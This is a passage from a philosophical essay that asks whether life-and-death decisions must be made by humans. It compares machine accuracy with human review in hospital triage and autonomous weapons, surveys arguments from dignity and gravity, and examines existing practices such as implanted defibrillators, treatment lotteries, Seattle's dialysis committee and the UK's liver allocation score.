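Even a reviewing doctor who seems careful, wrongly reversing only one in 200 of the program's correct decisions, would cause many deaths, because the program makes 99 correct decisions for every error. For every 100 errors there are 9,900 correct decisions, and the doctor would wrongly reverse about 50 of them. To break even, the doctor would have to catch about 50 of the 100 errors.

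More generally, let e be the program's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and r the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer reverses. Review saves lives only if c × e is greater than r × (1 − e). This condition becomes harder to meet as the program improves. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the program would make ten errors in 10,000 decisions. A doctor who caught all ten would still do more harm than good if they also reversed more than about one in a thousand of the correct decisions. Only experiments can show what c and r are for real reviewers.

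Human review is easier to defend in war than in a hospital if the reviewer can only stop attacks. With the same percentages, a weapon's operator would prevent 30 wrongful attacks and let 70 go ahead. The operator would also stop about 50 lawful attacks. Stopping those attacks does not wrongfully kill anyone, although the enemies who survive may go on to kill others. In a hospital with one bed, however, taking the bed from the right patient kills that patient.

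Anyone who defends the human-decider requirement has to account for these deaths. One response is that having humans decide is worth the extra deaths. In this example, if doctors must decide alone, 100 more people die than with the program, or one for every 100 decisions. If a doctor only has to review each case, about 20 more die, or one for every 500. But anyone who accepts some extra deaths must admit that the number could become too high. If the doctors' error rate were 10 per cent, leaving the decisions to them would lead to 900 more deaths than using the program. The requirement would then be one consideration to weigh against others, but it was supposed to hold no matter how good the outcome of breaking it.

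The other option is to call the requirement a constraint, a rule that we may not break even to save more lives. Most people accept some constraints, such as the rule that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. But that rule protects the one patient from being sacrificed for the five, and the program does not sacrifice anyone in this way. Before people know who will fall ill, each of them has a lower chance of a wrongful death if the hospital uses the program. It is hard to see why a constraint should forbid something that makes everyone it protects safer. The gravity of the decision does not explain this on its own. Dignity might, but not if Birnbacher is right that being killed by a machine is not demeaning in itself.

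This reply to the defender assumes that the program's errors affect patients more or less at random. If most of the errors affected patients from one poor district, those patients might be safer with the doctors, and they would have a strong complaint about the program even though it was better on average.

A good average can also hide the risk of a disaster. Doctors tend to make different mistakes on different days, but a fault in a program can affect every hospital using it at the same time. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016) mentions a military version of this worry, that autonomous weapons from several countries might interact unpredictably, as trading algorithms did in the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. Horowitz thinks the danger is smaller with a single missile that a person launches at a known kind of target than with a system that plans whole operations.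 Anyone who would give grave decisions to the more accurate decider should therefore consider the worst case as well as the average.

### Demanding perfection

Sparrow agrees with Arkin that soldiers often behave badly, but denies that their record sets the standard for machines. Suppose a soldier deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters. The soldier could not defend this by saying that other soldiers usually kill three. We can demand that soldiers never do this because each of them can comply, even though we know some won't. If we cannot reasonably expect a machine to comply fully, Sparrow thinks that sending it into battle makes sense only to someone who cares about nothing but the number of civilian deaths.

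This is a good answer to a soldier who makes excuses, but it is less helpful to a commander who has to choose between soldiers and machines. She can sincerely demand full compliance from her soldiers while knowing roughly how many civilians they will kill. If she ignores those expected deaths because the soldiers could behave better, civilians bear the consequences. She can think these deaths matter a great deal without believing that only numbers matter.

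Sparrow's argument also covers only some of the errors. We can demand that soldiers never murder or act carelessly, but not that they never make an honest mistake. A conscientious soldier may still mistake a camera for a gun, just as a good doctor may misjudge which patient is more likely to survive. If all 200 deaths in the invented example came from honest mistakes, nobody could have demanded that the doctors avoid them, so Sparrow's argument would give no reason to prefer the doctors. The argument applies much better to the misconduct in Arkin's survey, since the soldiers who kicked noncombatants could have chosen not to.

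### The comparison with self-driving cars

Sparrow does compare machines with humans when the machines are cars. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) conclude that it will be unethical for people to drive once driverless cars reduce the risk to others. Yet drivers, like soldiers, could all meet the standards we can demand of them, such as staying sober and paying attention. If this were enough to justify keeping soldiers in charge of weapons, it would seem to be enough to justify letting people drive.

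Dombrovszki accuses philosophers in general of such a double standard. He argues that almost every objection to autonomous weapons also applies to self-driving cars, which most philosophers treat far more kindly:

- **Recognition:** critics doubt that a weapon could tell civilians from fighters. But a car in a busy city must understand a police officer's hand signals, predict drivers who break the rules and notice pedestrians where there shouldn't be any. Dombrovszki doubts that this is easier.
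- **Malfunction and hacking:** these could turn a car or a whole network of traffic systems against civilians, yet few people want to stop developing them for that reason.
- **Responsibility:** when a self-driving car kills someone, philosophers look for a fair way to assign responsibility. When an autonomous weapon does so, many of them conclude that nobody should build such weapons.

Some of these comparisons are weak. Dombrovszki suggests that weapons would probably not endanger civilians because armies would use them only in militarised zones, but civilians often live where armies fight. In a note, he says that camouflage and deception are common on a battlefield, but he thinks this makes no difference to telling civilians from fighters, since both sides want that distinction to be clear. That is doubtful when fighters dress as civilians to avoid attack, whereas pedestrians want cars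 to see them.

Better engineering would also not remove the difference Heyns pointed to, that cars are meant to avoid harm and weapons to cause it. Dombrovszki thinks this difference explains much of the hostility to autonomous weapons, but replies that a state fighting a just war may use weapons to kill. He concludes that unless critics find a morally relevant difference, they should accept both technologies or reject both, though he says he is not arguing in favour of autonomous weapons. The comparison is most awkward for defenders of the human-decider requirement when a car has to choose whom to hit. If they let the car choose because it saves lives on average, they have already accepted the argument from accuracy.

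### Sparing the people who decide

Arkin's argument requires machines that behave better than soldiers, while the philosopher Erich Riesen's requires only that they behave as well. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, Riesen starts from a principle of Bradley Strawser's, one of the three philosophers who compared autonomous weapons to a sociopath. Strawser argued in 2010 that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death, and so should use remotely piloted drones wherever they work as well as crewed aircraft. Riesen adds two other risks: psychological harm and "moral risk", the risk of becoming guilty of a wrongful death. An autonomous weapon that obeyed the laws of war as reliably as a drone pilot would spare the pilot both of these risks.

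To show that moral risk matters, Riesen imagines a house containing three terrorist leaders and three civilians. Either one commander decides whether to bomb it, or a panel of eleven ethicists, civilians and commanders votes. Even if both were equally likely to decide correctly, Riesen would prefer the panel, because the guilt for a mistake would be divided. He compares guilt to pain, arguing that it is worse for one person to suffer 100 units of pain than for 100 people to suffer one unit each. Autonomous weapons would similarly spread the guilt for a mistake among designers, testers and regulators.

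But everyone on the panel is human and thinks about the people in that house. The example therefore supports sharing a decision among humans at least as well as it supports delegating one. Susienka would add that spreading the weight of a decision is part of the problem.

In Riesen's other argument, the people under attack benefit more. Soldiers can rarely capture an armed enemy alive without great danger to themselves. An army could have robots take that risk instead, and could then require more certainty before they fire or have them use non-lethal weapons. Riesen accepts that remote-controlled robots would bring much of the same benefit. He claims only that there are strong moral reasons to keep developing autonomous weapons, not that using them would be right all things considered.

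### Choices that are tragic whoever makes them

The argument from accuracy works only where one choice is correct. Suppose two patients of the same age are equally likely to survive and there is only one ventilator. No decider can choose more accurately than another, but the choice is still terrible for the person who has to make it.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that it can be good to hand some tragic choices to machines. By his definition, a choice is tragic if moral obligations or values conflict and no decision can reconcile them. The doctor has a duty to each patient and must fail one of them. Some philosophers deny that such conflicts are real, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Others think the doctor can resolve them by working out which patient would gain more years of healthy life.

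Danaher answers with a comparison by the philosopher Bernard Williams. If I believe that I got married on a Friday and learn that it was a Saturday, I drop the old belief entirely. But if I want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and choose Aruba, I may still regret missing New York. Williams thought that moral conflicts are like conflicts of desire. On this view, the doctor's duty to the patient who died remains even if the doctor chose well. Danaher adds that people's lives are not interchangeable, so saving one patient does not cancel what the doctor owed the other. Even if this is wrong, he says, such choices seem tragic to the people who make them, and their distress is real.

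Danaher thinks people have three ways of coping with tragic choices, each with a drawback. They may tell themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, which spares them distress but requires ignoring the truth. They may accept responsibility, which can build character but also exposes them to unfair blame, since any choice would have wronged someone. Or they may pass the choice to another person, who then suffers for them, as Facebook's moderators do when they look at traumatic material so that other users don't have to.

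A machine would not suffer, at least with present technology. Delegating a tragic choice to one could therefore relieve the doctor without burdening anybody else. But Danaher thinks this works only if we also stop looking for a human to hold responsible for the choice, and so accept a responsibility gap. Riesen, by contrast, thinks responsibility would move to other people.

Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices, and to systems we are confident will work reliably and engage with the moral trade-offs. He adds that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions, so they must keep making some hard choices themselves. The argument would not apply to machines that felt the distress humans feel. He calls his view a "moderate corrective" to the consensus that responsibility gaps are always bad.

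A lottery could also spare the doctor from choosing, without a sophisticated machine. Danaher agrees that lotteries are sometimes best, for instance when sailors on a sinking raft must decide who goes overboard. But he thinks a health service dividing money among hospitals needs something that can weigh many unequal considerations. This seems right, though it means a machine adds least in the purest tragic cases, where the two patients are alike and a coin toss would do.

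The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who delegate such a choice remain as responsible for the result as if they had made it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice that follows is not, as when two farmers sensibly take a dispute to an arbitrator. He also thinks nobody should blame people for tragic choices. That is a reason to protect the managers from blame, but the dead patient's family may want an explanation without wanting to blame anyone.

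Danaher's treatment of explanation is the weakest part of his case. Critics point out that programming a machine can make a tragic choice harder to ignore, because someone has to specify how much each value counts. Danaher answers that engineers can build systems that hide how they weigh the values, and that this can be an advantage in tragic cases. But if nobody can see how a system weighs the values, it is hard to be confident that the system engages with the trade-offs, as Danaher himself requires. Companies could also call a profitable choice tragic to escape responsibility for it. Danaher wants open discussion before anyone delegates these choices, and suggests insurance funds to compensate people for unexpected harm.

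Even with these safeguards, delegation relieves only some of the people involved. The doctor at the bedside no longer has to choose between two patients, but the committee that sets the rule must still decide questions such as whether age should count, and so it still faces the conflict between patients' claims.

### The burden as a deterrent

Relieving people of a terrible choice may also give them less reason to prevent it from arising. Doctors who dread choosing between patients have a strong motive to press for more ventilators. If a program chose for them, they might come to treat the shortage as normal.

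Sparrow raises the same worry about war, arguing that robotic weapons make it more likely because fewer of the attacker's own troops die. In the Blog of the APA, Riesen replies that this applies to anything that makes fighting safer, including remotely piloted drones, and that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be different. Dombrovszki likewise notes that gunpowder and steam power gave some armies a large advantage. These replies show that the problem is not unique to autonomous weapons, but it could still be large.

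It is less clear that the distress of the people who pull the trigger prevents many wars. Horowitz cites research finding that drone pilots suffer post-traumatic stress at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft, yet many people still fear that drones make war too easy for political leaders. If that fear is justified, the pilots' suffering has done little to restrain those leaders. A hospital could pressure the government more directly by letting a program allocate the ventilators and publishing the number of patients who died because there were too few.

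## Does the premise only restate the conclusion?

Palmer Luckey and Christof Heyns both start from the gravity of killing. Luckey concludes that an army should use the best technology it can get, and Heyns concludes that a human must decide afresh about each death. Since they draw opposite conclusions from the same premise, at least one of them must also be relying on another. Critics suspect that Heyns and others are assuming from the start that a human must decide, and that calling a decision "grave" is just another way of saying so.

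### Empty claims, circular arguments and basic principles

A tautology is true because of what its words mean. "Murder is wrong" is a tautology if "murder" means wrongful killing. A pacifist and a general can both accept it, because it doesn't specify which killings are wrongful.

An argument begs the question if its premise gives no support to the conclusion for anyone who doubts that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from the logician Richard Whately: unlimited freedom of speech must benefit the state, because it is in the community's interest that everyone can freely say what they think. This claim could be false, so it is not a tautology. But the premise repeats the conclusion in other words, so it gives a censor no reason to change their mind.

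A basic principle is a claim that people hold without deriving it from anything deeper. A plausible example is that it is bad for a child to be in pain. If asked why, most of us would have no further reason to give, but we would still believe it just as firmly. A basic principle has content, unlike a tautology, and it can't be a circular argument because it isn't an argument.

The premises of every valid argument already contain its conclusion, so that alone is no objection. The objection depends on how someone could come to know the premises. Suppose a nurse reasons that every bed on the ward is occupied, so bed six is occupied. If the nurse knows the ward is full from checking each bed, including bed six, the argument adds nothing. But if the nurse knows it only because a colleague said so, the nurse can learn something new about bed six from the argument. We should therefore ask whether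 anyone could have grounds for accepting the premises of the argument from gravity before deciding what they think about machines.

### What "grave" could mean

Most people who call a decision grave mean that a lot depends on it and that nobody can undo it. Life-and-death decisions are obviously grave in this sense, which is a good reason to make them accurately and review them, but a machine can do some of the reviewing. For example, two nurses may check the dose of a dangerous drug when one would be enough for paracetamol, and the pharmacy's software may block an order that could kill the patient.

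A defender of the requirement might instead define a grave decision as one that only a person may make. The conclusion then follows, but only because the definition contains it. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, quotes several statements that come close to this. In one, Rosert and Sauer write that upholding human dignity requires, at a minimum, that humans make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. If this requirement is part of what they mean by dignity, they can't also use dignity to justify it. Their complaint that machines reduce people to data points is a better argument, because it describes what the machines do to their victims.

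In another statement that Heller quotes, Heyns says that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision", even if it is more accurate than humans. He must think that the decision calls for something besides accuracy, because high stakes alone would favor a more accurate machine, which would be better at avoiding the wrong deaths. The argument depends on what else the decision calls for.

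The argument may sound so convincing because readers can easily shift from one meaning of "grave" to another without noticing. The table shows how each meaning affects the argument's two premises.

| What "grave" means | "Life-and-death decisions are grave" | "A human must make grave decisions" |
|---|---|---|
| The stakes are high and nobody can undo the result | True | Needs an argument |
| Only a human may make the decision | Needs an argument | True by definition |
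| The affected person has a claim to recognition, to a decider who understands death, or to someone answerable | Needs an argument | Needs an argument |

Someone who reads "grave" in the first row's sense in one premise and in the second row's sense in the other will find both premises undeniable. But the conclusion does not follow if the word changes meaning between the premises. If it has the same meaning in both, at least one premise needs support.

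The last row gives the defender the most to prove, but it also makes the argument worth having. In *Human dignity and autonomous robotics*, for example, the moral theologian Bernhard Koch proposes that whoever kills a person should at least be aware of killing a human being. A machine without consciousness has no such awareness, so for the machine, killing someone is no different from moving a pile of stones or potatoes. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, also looks to consciousness for the missing difference. Koch's premise does not mention who may decide, so it doesn't restate the conclusion. But he admits that moving from this premise to a violation of dignity requires "another intuition", and that the argument probably "stands on shaky ground".

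One can also value dignity and reject Koch's premise. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, an attack in a just war shows basic respect if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants, and minimizes incidental harm to them. A machine could meet this standard by acting as a responsible soldier would. People who agree that dignity matters can therefore disagree about whether a human must decide, so an appeal to dignity need not be circular. But the appeal is incomplete without a further premise connecting dignity to the need for a human decision.

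### If only humans can decide

The word "decide" can make the requirement empty too. On Heller's view, autonomous weapons do not decide anything, because the people who set the targeting rules have already decided to kill. If he is right, no weapon could ever violate a treaty that forbids machines to decide who dies.

Weizenbaum's vocabulary could lead to the same result. SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains that he saw deciding as a kind of computation, which people can program, and choosing as the product of human judgement. If machines can decide but never choose, a rule against letting them choose who dies forbids nothing. But Weizenbaum also gave a reason that doesn't depend on this definition and is open to argument: computers would always lack compassion and wisdom.

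Moor thought that computers really do make decisions. In a narrow sense, making a decision is just arriving at one, as when someone picks a card for a magician. In a broad sense, it includes examining the options and weighing them. Moor's example of the broad sense was Arthur Samuel's program for playing draughts, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the possible positions and improved its scoring with experience. Moor answered the objection that only a conscious being can decide by pointing out that drivers make complex decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

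Moor also distinguished the ability to make a decision from the authority to make it. Many people are able to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the authority to. The human-decider requirement is about authority, so it forbids delegation to a machine whatever we call the process inside it.

Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic reply to Heller along these lines in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. They object to a machine taking over a role that people have always understood to rest on human judgement. A defender can therefore drop the troublesome word and say that an army may not kill anyone unless a human has decided on that person's case. This rule clearly forbids something, but it needs its own defence, because Heller can still point to the human who set the targeting rules.

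Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, doubts that the lack of a case decision matters. He calls the programmer's rule decision a "macro-choice" and the weapon's selection of one combatant a "micro-choice". Suppose an artillery operator fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions. It kills one soldier but not the next, and perhaps nobody will know why. If this does not violate the dead soldier's dignity, Leveringhaus sees no reason why a machine's micro-choice should.

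Schwarz and Renic discuss a similar practice, reconnaissance by fire, in which soldiers shoot at a place without knowing who is there. They answer that these soldiers still understand what a human target is and what it means to kill one. This is true, but the officer who launches an autonomous weapon may understand it equally well. Schwarz and Renic argue that the officer's understanding is not enough because programming a weapon in advance differs from deciding to kill in the moment, especially when the weapon chooses from a broad range of targets. That may be right, but it is a claim about timing and knowledge, and the meaning of the word "decide" is not enough to support it.

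### Lim's search for a premise that is not circular

The philosopher Daniel Lim made the most careful attempt to find out whether the appeal to dignity is circular. Lim starts with the simplest version:

1. If an autonomous weapon kills someone, it kills them disrespectfully.
2. It is wrong to kill someone disrespectfully.
3. So if an autonomous weapon kills someone, the killing is wrong.

"Disrespectfully" here means in a way that violates human dignity. The argument is valid, but Lim thinks line 1 begs the question. Someone who sees nothing especially wrong with being killed by a machine will see nothing especially disrespectful about it either, so a defender of the argument needs an independent reason for line 1.

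Lim supports this with a challenge from Horowitz, who asks why it must be worse for a machine to kill someone instantly with a bullet than for a person to bludgeon them or set them on fire. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks death by machine is the worst kind of death, but it changes the manner of death along with the killer. A defender can agree that burning is far worse overall and still think the machine's bullet involves a wrong that a soldier's bullet would not. Saxton (2016), in *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?*, makes a fairer comparison by keeping the type of weapon the same. He asks whether soldiers killed by machine-gun fire in the trenches of the First World War had much more dignified deaths than soldiers killed by an autonomous machine gun in a future war would have. It is hard to say that they did, but a defender could reply that the gunners in the trenches barely made a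 human decision about their victims either.

To repair line 1, Lim turns to Peter Asaro's claim that the laws of war presuppose human agents. This suggests replacing line 1 with two lines: anyone killed by an autonomous weapon is killed by a non-human, and anyone killed by a non-human is killed disrespectfully. The first is arguably true by definition, so it adds nothing to the argument, and the second is no better supported than line 1. Lim argues that to make progress, we would have to know which human capacity makes a killing respectful.

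The candidate he examines at length is emotion. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn argued in 2013 that robots have no real notion of sacrifice and do not realise how terrible it is to kill the wrong person. On this version, the weapon's victims die disrespectfully because their killer feels nothing. Lim considers four replies:

- **The victim's experience:** Dieter Birnbacher says that victims do not care whether the killer can comprehend the value of their lives. Lim is not fully convinced, because a person can be humiliated without knowing it. In the film *The Truman Show*, a man does not know that his whole life is a television programme.
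- **Soldiers' emotions:** some soldiers lack the relevant emotions, and others have no time for them in battle. If a killing without such emotions is disrespectful, a ban on autonomous weapons might amount to a ban on human soldiers too.
- **The harm emotions do:** the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett suggests that fear and stress can change what people see. This may be why an American helicopter gunner in Iraq took a journalist's camera for a gun in 2007. Lim adds that a soldier who kills to survive may see the victim as little more than an obstacle.
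- **Emotions in machines:** Lim sees no reason in principle why a machine could not have them.

Lim's replies about soldiers show that emotion does not separate humans from machines in the way the human-decider requirement needs, but they leave open whether killing without emotion is disrespectful. Even if frightened soldiers often kill disrespectfully, a machine that feels nothing might do so too, and a defender could accept that much of what happens in war violates dignity.

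Lim then applies the same replies to the relation between killer and victim that Sparrow took from Nagel, which Lim thinks depends on human intention. This is too quick, because a soldier who aims a rifle at someone and fires normally intends to shoot that person, even if soldiers in combat seldom feel the gravity of killing. This reply therefore doesn't defeat Sparrow's version, though Sparrow still has to explain why an officer's intention in launching the weapon is not enough.

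Lim concludes that human dignity can't justify a ban that would hold no matter how good the technology became. He leaves open whether gaps in accountability or the wider effects on war could justify one.

### Testing the three defences

Lim's method suggests testing a bridging premise by asking whether someone could accept it and still doubt that a human must decide. Heyns's claim that a human must decide afresh about each death fails this test, because accepting it means accepting the conclusion. Sparrow's defence does better, because a reader could find Nagel's account of respect between enemies convincing without having any opinion about machines. The argument from understanding also passes, because someone can agree with Skerker and colleagues that only a being with duties can hold a permission to kill without having decided whether a weapon has duties.

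The demand for an answerable human most clearly avoids restating the conclusion, since Ronald Arkin accepts it and would still let machines decide individual cases. But because someone can accept the demand and still reject the conclusion, it can't establish on its own that a human must decide.

A second test is to change the decider and keep everything else the same. Suppose two hospitals allocate ventilators under the same rule, make equally few mistakes and offer families the same investigation if something goes wrong, but a doctor chooses the patient in one and a program does in the other. If our objection to the program disappears, we were probably worried about errors or accountability. If it remains, we object to a program making the decision at all.

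Someone who cares only about answerability has no reason to prefer the doctor, because both hospitals can answer to the families. Someone who thinks patients have a claim to recognition has a reason only if the doctor gives each patient some thought. A doctor who only reads off the highest score gives them no more recognition than the program does. The argument from understanding may still favour this doctor, who has the capacity to grasp what a death means. But then being human matters only as a sign of that capacity.

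The aircraft that can fly either autonomously or under remote control provides the same test for war. Deane-Peter Baker, who described this case for The Strategy Bridge, had found only "strong assertions" and no convincing account of how autonomous weapons undermine dignity in a way other weapons do not.

It is hard to be sure that we have kept everything else the same. Zając (2024), in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, suspects that people who sense a violation of dignity are picturing attacks that break the laws of war, or relationships that enemy soldiers do not have. We may assume that the machine is as accurate as the soldier but still imagine one that shoots the wrong people. A judgement that remains after the comparison is therefore some evidence for the requirement, but not proof.

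A premise is also more credible if it explains something besides the case it was meant to settle. Zając asks that any objection to autonomous weapons use a standard that we can apply to other weapons, such as whether a weapon would upset the balance between nuclear powers. He thinks that whether a soldier can use a weapon honourably does not meet this requirement, because critics ask this only about autonomous weapons.

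The premise of the argument from understanding does more than restate the conclusion. Few people would let a four-year-old decide whether to switch off a parent's ventilator, even if the child happened to choose what the doctors recommended. One natural explanation is that the child does not understand what death is. This explanation has nothing to do with machines, so critics could not accuse a defender of inventing it to rule machines out.

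Recognition explains a good deal as well, including the unease about mandatory death sentences and trials in the defendant's absence. But it may also condemn accepted ways of killing in war. Leveringhaus argues that many of these resemble autonomous killing so closely that either all of them threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or none do. This leaves out differences of degree, since a gunner who knows roughly who is in a trench may show its occupants more respect than someone who lays a mine and leaves. Still, a defender who wants to condemn only the autonomous weapon must say at what point on this scale a way of killing becomes too disrespectful to accept.

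Other accounts of dignity have worse problems. Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and diplomat, complained on an ICRC blog that people use dignity as a "conversation stopper". She considers the idea that dignity rests on our ability to make our own choices. Every weapon that kills people destroys this ability, so the idea can't single out autonomous weapons. If dignity is instead a matter of rank, Pop points out, then being killed by a virus is also an insult.

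Answerability explains why surgeons keep records and why officers must report civilian deaths. But neither practice requires a human to make the decision in every case, so answerability doesn't explain that requirement.

### Can the requirement be basic?

A defender can say that the requirement needs no premises. Justification has to stop somewhere, and perhaps it is simply wrong to let a machine decide who dies. This reply would avoid the charge of circularity, because a basic principle is not derived from anything. But the word "gravity" would then describe how strongly the defender holds the principle and would no longer be a reason for it.

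*The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* takes this approach openly. It is a personal essay from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars and campaigners that has not endorsed it. ICRAC's founding statement had only proposed discussing whether machines should be kept from deciding to kill, but its later Berlin Statement called such decisions unacceptable. According to the essay, nobody claimed that law, philosophy or science could prove this belief. Instead, "we declared a new principle," which had to be new because the threat was new.

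The author had a good reason for not relying on existing law. A robot that recognises armed people may endanger fewer bystanders than a 500-pound bomb dropped on their building, so the duty to spare civilians can't rule out every autonomous weapon. The author hoped instead that an almost universal repugnance at machines deciding to kill could drive a campaign against these weapons.

States can create a legal rule by declaring it, as when a country decides that everyone will drive on the left, but nobody can make a moral claim true that way. If the principle is meant to show that autonomous killing was wrong before any treaty, we need some way to judge whether the principle is correct.

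We can have evidence for a basic principle even without proof. It is some evidence if people still believe the principle after careful thought, including people who disagree about much else. It is further evidence if they still believe it in cases where the machine is as accurate as a human and someone will answer for mistakes, and if the principle fits their other firm convictions.

We have less reason to accept a principle if something other than its truth would explain why people believe it. Leveringhaus warns that disgust, or the "yuck" factor, is an unreliable guide to ethics, because harmless things can disgust people and serious wrongs may not. In a 1970 article that Downes discusses, Weizenbaum proposed rejecting research that ought to disgust every civilised person, such as connecting an animal's visual system and brain to a computer. Such work could now help researchers develop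 implants for blind people, and many who would once have found it repulsive might welcome it. The ICRAC essay compares the killer robot to the metal skeleton in the *Terminator* films. If our aversion comes partly from such films, it is weaker evidence that autonomous weapons are wrong.

Another reason to doubt the principle is that it conflicts with a firmer conviction. Almost everyone thinks it is right to fit a patient with a defibrillator that shocks a failing heart without a doctor's approval. A defender can limit the principle to killing, but should then be able to explain why killing differs from saving, and others can examine that reason.

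Moor's own exception shows how one might defend reserving a decision for humans by giving a reason for it. He thought computers should never decide our basic goals and values, because we want them to work for our ends, and a computer that could change those ends might promote its own welfare over ours. This reserves a very general decision for humans, but not the decisions in particular cases that concern critics of autonomous weapons. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that we can keep computers out of decisions about values, since the decisions computers make already involve values.

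People who would give the decision to whoever makes the fewest mistakes also rely on a basic principle, that fewer wrongful deaths are better than more. Both sides accept this principle, at least when other things are equal, but only one side accepts that a human must decide. Zając observes that the two sides often differ in their most basic intuitions and that no major participant has changed their mind. Stating that a human must decide therefore won't persuade anyone who lacks the intuition, though it might still be true.

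Zając puts the burden of proof on those who want a ban for such reasons, because they are asking countries under threat, such as Ukraine and Taiwan, to give up a weapon that might protect them. He goes too far in demanding premises that everyone accepts, since hardly any moral argument could meet that standard. But it is reasonable to expect a stronger argument from someone who wants to bind others, including countries that may lose a war as a result, than from a soldier who personally refuses to use such weapons on the basis of an intuition.

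The ICRAC essay's author gives other reasons for a ban. Autonomous weapons could start an arms race, set off fighting through unforeseen interactions, and continue a war after people would have stopped. These reasons are serious, but they concern consequences that better engineering or a different kind of weapon might avoid. They also would not apply to a program that allocates ventilators.

The author also makes an exception to the principle that humans must control any use of violent force, even against other machines. The author would let a ship's guns fire automatically at incoming missiles, under human supervision, because events move too fast for people and the case for protecting the crew is so compelling. This is sensible, but it means weighing the principle against the lives that would be lost by following it. Anyone who makes this exception for a ship's crew has to explain why they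 would not make one for civilians whom a more accurate weapon would spare.

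## Practices that already do without a human decider, and some that forbid it

People already leave some life-and-death decisions to machines or chance. Ships' guns are one example, but doctors also implant devices that shock a heart when they detect a dangerous rhythm, drug companies allocate some treatments by lottery, and computers rank patients for donor livers. If these practices are acceptable, defenders of the human-decider requirement have to explain why they are exceptions. Courts in the United States and India, however, have struck down laws that imposed death sentences by a general rule.

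### A device that chooses when to shock

An implanted defibrillator sits under the skin of the chest and uses a wire to measure the time between heartbeats. A cardiologist programs it to treat any rhythm that stays above a set rate for longer than a set time. The device may first try a burst of rapid pacing. If that fails, it charges, checks that the dangerous rhythm is still there, and delivers a shock. The cardiologist makes the rule decision when programming the device, which then makes every case decision.

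An implanted defibrillator can err by missing a lethal rhythm or by shocking a patient whose heart is racing harmlessly, which is painful and sometimes dangerous. In a trial of 1,500 patients that Arthur Moss and colleagues published in 2012, raising the heart rate that triggers treatment from 170 to 200 beats a minute prevented most of the unnecessary treatments and cut the death rate by about half. The people who set that rate can therefore greatly affect who survives without taking part in any individual decision.

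It is hard to see why a patient would want a cardiologist in a control room to approve each shock, even without delay, if the approval prevented no errors. This is a reason to doubt a defender who says we accept the device only because no doctor could arrive in time. The patient has also agreed to the device and can ask a doctor to switch off the shocks, as some people do when they are dying of another illness.

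### Leaving it to chance

In a lottery, nobody decides who wins. In 2020 the drug company Novartis used one to give away up to 100 doses of Zolgensma to children in countries that had not yet approved the drug. Zolgensma is a gene therapy for a muscle disease that in its worst form usually kills untreated babies before they are two. The University of Pittsburgh's hospitals used a lottery that year for remdesivir, a Covid drug then in short supply, and gave people from poorer neighbourhoods a better chance of getting it.

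The ethicist James Childress defended such lotteries in a 1970 essay, *Who Shall Live When Not All Can Live?* He thought doctors should first exclude patients whom the treatment could not help, then leave the choice among the rest to chance, by drawing lots or treating whoever came first. This respects people equally because it doesn't rank them by their usefulness to others. Patients who lose also don't have to hear that someone judged their lives less worth saving. The philosopher John Broome later gave a related argument from fairness. If several people have equal claims to something only one can have, giving each an equal chance is the nearest we can come to satisfying every claim.

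Some patient groups objected to the Novartis lottery, and it does seem harsh to let a draw decide which baby lives. A draw can also save fewer lives if one patient is much more likely to benefit than another. These are objections to the shortage itself or to ignoring differences between patients, and they would remain if a company executive chose which babies to treat.

Lotteries are awkward for Susienka's view that recognition respect requires a human to endorse the judgement in each person's case. She could fairly reply that a lottery involves no judgement about anyone, so there is nothing to endorse. But then a hospital could let a computer choose patients at random, and her objection would apply only to programs that compare people.

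### The Seattle committee

In 1960 the physician Belding Scribner and his colleagues in Seattle found a way to connect patients to a dialysis machine repeatedly, so that people with kidney failure could live for years. When the city's dialysis centre opened in 1962, it had room for only a few of these patients. Doctors ruled out those they considered medically unsuitable, including children and people over 45. A committee of seven anonymous volunteers then chose among the rest. Its members were a minister, a lawyer, a housewife, a banker, a labour leader, a state official and a surgeon.

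Nobody gave the committee selection criteria, so its members developed their own. The journalist Shana Alexander reported in *Life* magazine in November 1962 that they considered applicants' income, marriages, children, education, jobs and churchgoing, and what each might contribute in future. In 1968 David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier accused the committee of judging people by its own middle-class values. They wrote that a nonconformist like Henry David Thoreau would have fared badly before the committee if his kidneys had failed. Most of this rationing ended after 1972, when Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to nearly everyone with kidney failure.

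The committee met the human-decider requirement as well as any group could. Its members had time, understood that the people they rejected would die, and considered each applicant individually. This does not refute the requirement, since a human decision could be necessary without being enough to make a choice right. But it is a problem for anyone who thinks that human attention is what shows respect. Stephen Darwall distinguishes recognition respect from appraisal respect, which is esteem for someone's merits. The committee appraised applicants at length, and those it rejected might have preferred that a coin toss decide.

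### Britain's liver score

At the end of March 2025, 584 adults were on the active waiting list for a liver in the United Kingdom, according to NICE's *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants*. Until 2018, a donor liver usually went first to a local transplant centre, where doctors gave it to the sickest patient of a suitable size and blood group. Now, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Roadshow Presentation*, a computer combines 21 facts about the patient with seven about the donor and offers the liver to the named patient anywhere in the country who is expected to gain the most from it.

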